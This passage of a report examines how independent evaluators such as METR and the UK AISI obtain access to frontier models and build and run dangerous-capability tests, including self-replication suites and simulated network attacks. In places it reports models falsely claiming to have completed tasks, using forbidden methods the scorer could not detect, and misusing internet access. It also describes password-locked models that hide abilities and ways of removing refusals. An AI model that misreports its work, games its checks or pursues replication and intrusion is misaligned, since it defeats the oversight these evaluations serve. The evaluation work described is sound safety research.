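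METR's terms for the November assessment were better in this respect. Under the transparency approach it published in October 2026, a developer may remove confidential information, but METR may tell readers that information was removed and whether any finding depends significantly on it. METR stated at the top of the report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR has also proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish the evidence called for in its guidance on loss of control, including evidence of how much AI is speeding up research inside the company.

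The right to describe redactions is most useful when the evaluator has seen the redacted text. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered each of five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to some of the labels but thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers of that review could therefore give the gaps little weight. METR acknowledged that readers of the November assessment, who could not do this, had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

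### Payment, goodwill and self-restraint

None of these engagements was paid. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by staff at frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. These arrangements protect it from the pressure on auditors to go easy on a client to keep the fee.

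METR describes its free use of the companies' models as significant. It also uses them for research and engineering, so a company in a dispute with METR could make that other work more expensive. METR probably depends less on this free use than on access itself, because a donor could pay for use of the models, but an evaluator can examine a company such as Anthropic only with that company's permission.

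METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. One result was the option to leave silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

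It is hard to know how much this matters. An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, whoever they concern. But METR may have asked for stronger proof of unflattering claims than of flattering ones, and readers cannot check because they never see the claims it dropped. METR stands by its conclusions.

Relying on Anthropic's goodwill for access has not entirely stopped METR from criticising the company. In May 2026 METR published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the analysis in some detail. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic kept working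 with METR after the May criticism and widened its access. A company less keen to be seen welcoming scrutiny might have reduced or ended that access, and a voluntary arrangement would not have prevented it.

METR does not present its work as a substitute for oversight. The AI Alignment Forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful accountability. METR repeated the caution for GPT-5.6 Sol.

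Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that would make independence depend less on auditors' personal integrity. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships with the companies they assess. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they audit. This problem will become more pressing as commercial firms take up the work, since few of them can fund themselves through donations.

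### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on whether a company's staff feel able to speak to the evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

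The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

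The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who passes secrets to an outsider without permission, even one it has invited in. But whatever the true cause of the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may share now have a strong reason to tell an evaluator less. Only months earlier, METR had praised OpenAI for sharing information about internal incidents, which comes from people who know about the incidents and are willing to discuss them.

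A clearer contract could specify which subjects staff may discuss with the evaluator and protect those who keep to these subjects. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a liaison to manage communication during an evaluation, which would save time and prevent accidental disclosures. But if every conversation went through the liaison, the company would control what the evaluator heard, so the evaluator should be able to choose some of the people it interviews.

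### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

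Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

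Other industries have ways to give outsiders access safely, and Charnock and colleagues think most of them would work for AI. A company can let an evaluator study the model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. It can also keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises, issue temporary accounts and record who opened which file. These measures take up the developer's staff time in the busy weeks before a release.

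Anthropic has moved towards having evaluators work on site. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still redact certain sensitive findings.

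Trade secrets caused the most trouble in the November assessment. Anthropic said that its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The company's reason also has some merit on safety grounds, because a public recipe for faster AI research would worsen the race that the assessment was about. But the best evidence is likely to stay hidden even if relations between METR and Anthropic improve, because the details that best explain why a company is progressing quickly are also the most useful to its competitors.

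### From access to evidence

An evaluator with access still has to choose a question it can answer from the material and know enough to interpret what it finds. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw reasoning, but could not produce a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. The METR team was not unanimous about its main conclusion.

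Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR team at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is harder to arrange than expertise. If METR publishes a task and a score, another group can catch a mistake by running the same task on the released model. But nobody can repeat fifteen confidential interviews or reanalyse redacted data without Anthropic's permission.

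Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. For the November assessment, a regulator with technical staff could have read the redacted evidence and judged whether METR's conclusions followed from it. A second evaluator with the same access could also have done this, provided it formed its own view before reading METR's.

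## Building test tasks for dangerous autonomous work

A test task is a piece of work that an evaluator can give to different agents and judge the same way each time. Good tasks are expensive because they need clear instructions, a safe place to run, a fair scoring method and, usually, skilled people who attempt the same work for comparison. A task also stops being useful for measuring how capable new models are once all of them can do it.

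### The parts of a task

METR's main collection of tasks is HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts to each task: instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs; starter resources, such as code, data or documentation; and a scoring function, which is code that marks the result between 0 and 1. Where partial credit is possible, METR decides what mark counts as success. The agent works through a command line, and every HCAST task can be solved by editing text there.

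METR also measures how hard the task is for people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, and has them do the task in the same environment as the agent. It records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not distort much.

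These human baselines can make tasks look shorter or longer than they are. METR ignores failed attempts, which probably makes long tasks look too short, since more than half of the attempts failed on many of them. The pay scheme made this worse by rewarding people who gave up early and moved on to something they were better at. The contractors were also new to each problem, which can make tasks look too long. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A "one-hour task" is therefore an hour's work for someone skilled but new to the project, and someone who knew the project might finish it in minutes.

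Before using a task, METR has at least one person complete it to confirm that it is possible, but this doesn't catch every fault. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and rewrote the definitions of 40, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). An evaluator that never rechecks its old tasks will wrongly attribute the effects of some of these faults to the model.

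A model may also recall a task's solution from its training data instead of working it out. METR's main defence is to keep most of its tasks private and, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, to run them only through services that do not retain the data. Evaluators can also check for leaks by comparing a model's scores with its results on fresh problems. Three models did about as well on the five recent, unpublished problems from METR's own code as their earlier scores predicted, when difficulty was measured by the contractors' times. Five problems provide only weak evidence, but a large leak in the older tasks would probably have made the models do worse than predicted on the new ones.

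### Tasks of minutes, hours and days

In one HCAST task, the agent receives the input files for a molecular simulation in the software package oxDNA and has to find and fix a bug in them. The task takes a skilled person about nine minutes.

One eight-hour task gives the agent a program that tests share-trading strategies on past data. The agent has to make the program 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while keeping all its functions. A computer can score the work by timing the new version and comparing its output with the original's.

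AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours, or two and a half working days. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps in which the agent explores the network, exploits flaws, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and works out how unfamiliar programs operate. The agent has the standard hacking tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, and may process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still shows how far the agent got.

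### What the main suites sample

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules, and its results apply most directly to work similar to those tasks. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. HCAST's tasks are mostly realistic work that a professional with a few years' experience could do. Many other benchmarks consist of problems picked because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people.

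RE-Bench is narrower and harder, with seven machine learning research problems that are each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, someone has scrambled the part of a language model that represents words as numbers, and the agent has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, the agent uses small experiments to predict the best design for a much larger training run. AI companies do this kind of work every day, so RE-Bench is directly relevant to the threat of automated AI research. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. Those people were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the score an agent has to match.

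METR's 2025 suite had 170 tasks, including 66 very short ones added for older models. Its enlarged suite of January 2026 has 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It also had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and it believes they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks can greatly affect the results. Under the new suite, METR's estimate of GPT-5's ability rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation.

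AISI built a test suite for rogue replication, described in *RepliBench*. Its researchers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through everything that would have to happen first. They identified four abilities. Three largely match those in the 2023 pilot study (getting resources, copying and survival), and the fourth is obtaining the model's own weights, which the pilot had left out.

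RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent must open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated checks by email and text message. Another tests whether it can copy model weights to an outside server despite security measures such as encryption. In a third, the agent must install a copy of itself on another machine, and that copy must then do the same.

AISI tested seven models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. None of the seven could pass a bank-style identity check, which required a fake identity card and a matching selfie, though AISI expected newer image generators to change that. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has since found self-replication abilities improving fast, so the early scores should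 not reassure anyone about current models.

AISI uses two kinds of test for hacking. Its narrow suite contains self-contained challenges, many in the "capture the flag" format, where the agent breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks, built by experts, with weaknesses that form a chain of attack. AISI explains that the chain begins after the attacker has entered the network, so a range does not test whether an agent could get that far unaided. The narrow suite has many more tasks and human timings, but the ranges better show whether an agent can sustain a long attack in which each step depends on the last.

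### Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, so AISI expected that a larger budget would have improved its score.

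AISI's other range at the time was "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Evaluators have to find out where an agent failed before they interpret the failure.

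AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement much more likely.

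The two versions also confused people outside AISI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a public argument about the model to benchmark results from the early version. That version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but Anthropic had released the stronger version to its partners. A report on a model therefore needs to name the checkpoint it evaluated.

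The ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software. Agents also weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, though on a real network such actions may get an intruder removed partway through the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. Even this narrow conclusion is worrying, because many small organisations have weak security.

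### Choices in designing a task

METR runs each of its tasks six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. Few evaluators could pay experts to mark that many, so METR uses automatic scoring, which is quick and treats every model alike. But a program can only mark work that has a clear right answer or a number to improve, which rules out many jobs that depend on judgement. It can also miss rule-breaking. One RE-Bench problem forbids certain programming methods, but models sometimes used them indirectly and the scoring code could not detect it.

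METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. For the problems from METR's own code, the maintainers marked each solution as they would a colleague's. They gave full marks if they could use it as it was, a quarter of the marks if it first needed minor changes, and none if it needed a fundamental rewrite. On one of the harder problems, a contractor earned a quarter of the marks after working for 113 minutes, while all three AI models scored zero in every attempt.

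This limitation matters especially for catastrophic risk. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR added eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR found agents significantly weaker when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. A rogue agent would need these abilities to avoid being caught. An evaluator that uses only automatic scoring could therefore overestimate how close a model is to surviving on its own, and might also fail to notice when models gain these abilities. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, some of them scored by its staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

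In real work, a single mistake may be disastrous, other people react to what one does, and resources run short. Few HCAST tasks have these features. METR left out tasks with heavy penalties for single mistakes partly because people would have failed them more often, making human baselines more expensive. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence that a suite of clean tasks can track progress even if it overstates ability, though none of the tasks was as messy as running a criminal business while evading the police.

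Realism can also conflict with safety. For RepliBench, AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could, but some models noticed that the environment was artificial and refused to continue. For some hacking tests, AISI instead gave agents internet access, which a real attacker would have. It restricted that access in 2026 after some agents misused it (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

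Evaluators must also decide how much to publish. Keeping tasks secret keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating a test or spotting a broken task. METR compromises by publishing its raw results and analysis code and sharing a small subset of HCAST tasks on request. It has also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, so other groups can run their own tasks in the same system. An evaluator could also publish tasks once the best models have mastered them, when a leak would do little harm. Outsiders could then check old results, but not the ones that matter for the latest release.

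Finally, evaluators must choose how closely a task reproduces the harmful act. In a cyber range, the agent breaks into real computers, and the test is safe only because the evaluator owns them. Success is therefore fairly direct evidence that the agent could attack a real network with similar weaknesses. Replication is harder to stage, so RepliBench tests its components separately, and AISI claims only that a model that cannot do all of them probably cannot replicate.

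Whether a failed task shows that a model lacks an ability depends on why the model failed. In RepliBench, some models reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, and others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A reviewer who saw only the scores could mistake either behavior for inability.

### When the tasks become too easy

A suite is saturated when the best models succeed at nearly everything in it. The evaluator can still say that a model is at least as capable as the suite's hardest tasks require, but not how much more it could do. Saturation weakens inability arguments the most.

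METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but in its next progress report it described the new version as already nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that its measurements were unreliable for models that could handle tasks longer than about 16 hours.

In June METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release. To get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, METR used only 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on AI research. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. However, it occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

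METR could not set an upper limit even though the model failed some tasks, probably because scattered failures show only that the model is unreliable. An upper limit would require a level of difficulty at which the model fails consistently. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use.

METR still reached a judgement by combining the scores with the general trend in AI capabilities and a little information from Anthropic. It thought Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The weaknesses METR saw in the open-ended task make this plausible. But METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

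AISI's narrow hacking suite has the same problem. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit because without it the success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. The limit allows a fair comparison between models, but the resulting figure understates what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

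Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but calibrating them takes a great deal of human time. The human baselines in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues took 2,529 hours for more than 800 attempts. The same amount of work would cover only about 15 attempts at month-long tasks, and many of those would fail. In March 2026 a METR staff member predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. METR added much longer tasks in November, but it described the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

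Evaluators can lower the cost by choosing long tasks that a computer can check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. By mid-2026, agents could complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. Such benchmarks let evaluators test longer and harder work, but only work with a clear goal, where agents are already strongest.

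AISI tried to get ahead of AI systems' improving abilities with a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

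GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the Zero Energy range, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range still had no security team watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. But the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Results on the range therefore went from no successes to complete success with no partial scores in between, and AISI could not tell from them whether the newer models could have broken into a harder network, or how much harder it could have been.

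## Drawing out the model's full ability

An agent can fail a task it is able to do. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that no model could carry out the attack. A confusing prompt, a broken tool or a refusal can also make an agent seem less capable than it is.

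Elicitation is meant to remove such obstacles. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability someone could draw out later. A large gap is dangerous because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and a developer cannot take back published or stolen weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends that the score reflect what the model could do after about as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would attempt.

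Such improvement can cost little compared with training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as giving it tools, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the extra computing power needed in training for the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe older models, and the gains can't be multiplied together because the techniques helped with different tasks.

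### Telling a fault from a limit

METR (2024) published guidelines that sort an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on nearly every task | A bug cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the model waits for a human to approve its plan | Fix the fault and run the task again, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
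| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, or cannot use something it read earlier | Try to fix the problem on practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain in the test |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or reduce it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

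A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if the model repeatedly errs in the same direction. For example, some training or a line in the prompt might correct a model's habit of always underestimating how hard tasks are, but a model that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others is probably bad at judging difficulty.

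Counting a spurious failure as a success gives the model the most credit, but it is the weakest evidence of ability, because an agent that refused at the first step might have got stuck at the fifth anyway. An evaluator with enough time should therefore fix the fault and run the task again. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly classes real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if the evaluator misses fixable weaknesses. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not tested whether the categories behave as it expected. It still looks for spurious failures in its time-horizon measurements.

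### Repairing the set-up

The evaluator starts by checking the environment, since better prompting can't make up for a missing file. The scoring code may also be wrong, or a website may block automated visitors. If busy servers delay the model's next reply, an interactive program the agent has started may time out before the reply arrives.

Scores can reveal a fault in the set-up. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. Scores this uneven may mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the software sometimes crashes. Frequent failures on easy tasks also suggest a poor set-up. Evaluators can also run the whole procedure on a familiar older model and see whether its score is about what they would expect.

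The prompt and the scaffold come next. A prompt of a few lines can give the model the date, explain its tools, tell it how many tokens it has left and remind it to check its answer before submitting. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the agent reason in writing, use a command line and keep working when the record of a long task no longer fits in the model's memory. In AISI's experiments, for example, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a long record with a summary the model wrote.

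METR chooses between scaffolds by trying them on a small set of development tasks. The candidates include simple research scaffolds and the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. METR then measures the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. If an evaluator used the same tasks for both steps, it might build an agent that is good at those tasks and little else, and the score would be too high.

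Small changes to a scaffold can substantially raise a model's performance, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended, so it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

### More tokens

Until late 2025, raising the token limit rarely changed a result, because agents lost track of their work or got stuck long before they reached it. This has changed, at least for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run alongside the evaluator Irregular, in which recent models made good use of token limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last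 few points took by far the most tokens.

A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a government institute to stop early on short puzzles, though it becomes a better reason as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

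The token limit can greatly change a headline result. AISI estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. The larger figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's narrow hacking suite takes a person 12 hours, but that alone can't explain a sevenfold difference. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a low limit can understate both current ability and the speed of progress.

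Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the token budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a larger budget made almost no difference.

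According to AISI, more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or try its exploit and immediately see whether it works. It can't check its answer to a medical question this way, and someone planning a biological experiment may wait weeks for the result. Evaluators should therefore not assume that the gains in hacking carry over to other threats.

### More attempts

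An evaluator can also use the tokens for fresh attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Real attempts are not fully independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly have helped with the mixed group.

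The number of attempts a model should get at a task depends on the threat. A criminal looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, but a rogue agent that trips an alarm may not get another chance. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for developers, recommends allowing many attempts when the threat model makes them realistic.

An agent also scores higher if it finds out when its answers are wrong. AISI let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Their eventual success rate was 1.39 times that of their first answers without feedback, and 2.03 times when AISI told them whether each answer was correct. Even the lower figure overstates how well a real user without an answer key would do, because AISI gave credit if any submission was right, whereas the user would have to guess which one to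 trust.

### Refusals and further training

METR counts a refusal as a spurious failure, since a small amount of fine-tuning will usually remove it. Unless the developer supplies a helpful-only model, evaluators have to look for a way around the safeguards, which takes time away from the test. They also need to read the runs for less obvious refusals. Some models do part of the task and suggest that somebody else finish it, or write instructions for a human when they could have done the work themselves.

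Fine-tuning the model is the most thorough form of elicitation. METR recommends training it at least to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. Ideally, the evaluator also trains it on tasks similar to the test, but never on solutions to the test itself.

To test whether fine-tuning uncovers hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt began and ended with a password, and a weak model's answers when it did not. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They also trained the model to give weak answers to decoys such as "Swordfish are the best fish," so that only the right phrase would work.

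Anyone who tested a locked model without the password would have thought it weak. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability, and training on one kind of problem could also restore ability on other kinds. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, also often worked, but the researchers considered fine-tuning less reliable without good demonstrations. METR suggests that evaluators try their own procedure on a password-locked model. If they cannot recover an ability they know is there, they should not trust a low score from a new model very much.

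The experiments are encouraging, but the researchers installed the locks by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may undo such a lock more easily than it would change a habit the model picked up another way. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also raises some mundane problems. A model might do a task best by a method no human would use, so training it on human demonstrations could make it worse. The training might also need more examples than the evaluator has. Both problems can arise without the model underperforming on purpose, which would make elicitation harder still.

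### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can always improve a model's score a little more, so they need a rule for when to stop. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the evaluator works through the development tasks and fixes the most important causes of failure until no spurious failures remain. They must also have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the top five if new types keep appearing. The evaluator runs the test set only after meeting both conditions. An outsider can then read the failed runs and check whether the rules allowed each failure to stand.

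The evaluators then state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR recommends later asking another team to try to find one. This is a good test of the claim, but the result may come after the model is released.

AISI checks whether a model's score is still rising at the limit of its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and converts the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Less than one point counts as weak growth. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, the rate is about 3.3 points, so its score has not levelled off. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores there are lower bounds on their ability. A flat curve is more reassuring,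 but the evaluator has to check that it wasn't caused by a time limit or a cap on the number of actions.

Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It falls as a larger budget allows the first successes, then rises as hopeless runs continue. The budget at the lowest point is the most economical for an attacker who wants many successes, but it is a poor place to stop raising the budget if the threat is a wealthy attacker who needs only one.

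It remains unsettled how much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers a rule that they should put in more effort than an attacker would, but judges it too conservative and a poor use of time. The AI Security Institute adjusts its effort to the threat. When the concern is an inexperienced criminal, its prompts should resemble what such a person would write. The threat from a well-resourced group justifies more specialised work.

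### What an evaluator cannot try

METR hoped in 2024 that an experienced small team could do this amount of elicitation within a month. In 2026 it had ten business days with some of Anthropic's models, though it usually needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon measurement alone. The AI Security Institute's quickest tier of tests takes a few days, and the institute has low confidence that such tests find the best a model can do. The institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated actor could.

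Evaluators also often lack permission to fine-tune the model, so they cannot rule out that someone who stole the weights could draw out much more capability by doing so. The developer can partly make up for this by doing the fine-tuning itself, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but the evaluator then has to trust that the developer tried hard.

Nobody can test a model with tools that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that improvements to a frontier model are hard to govern because many different actors could develop them. A developer that sells access to its model can at least retest it when a better scaffold appears and restrict it if necessary, which is not possible once the weights are published.

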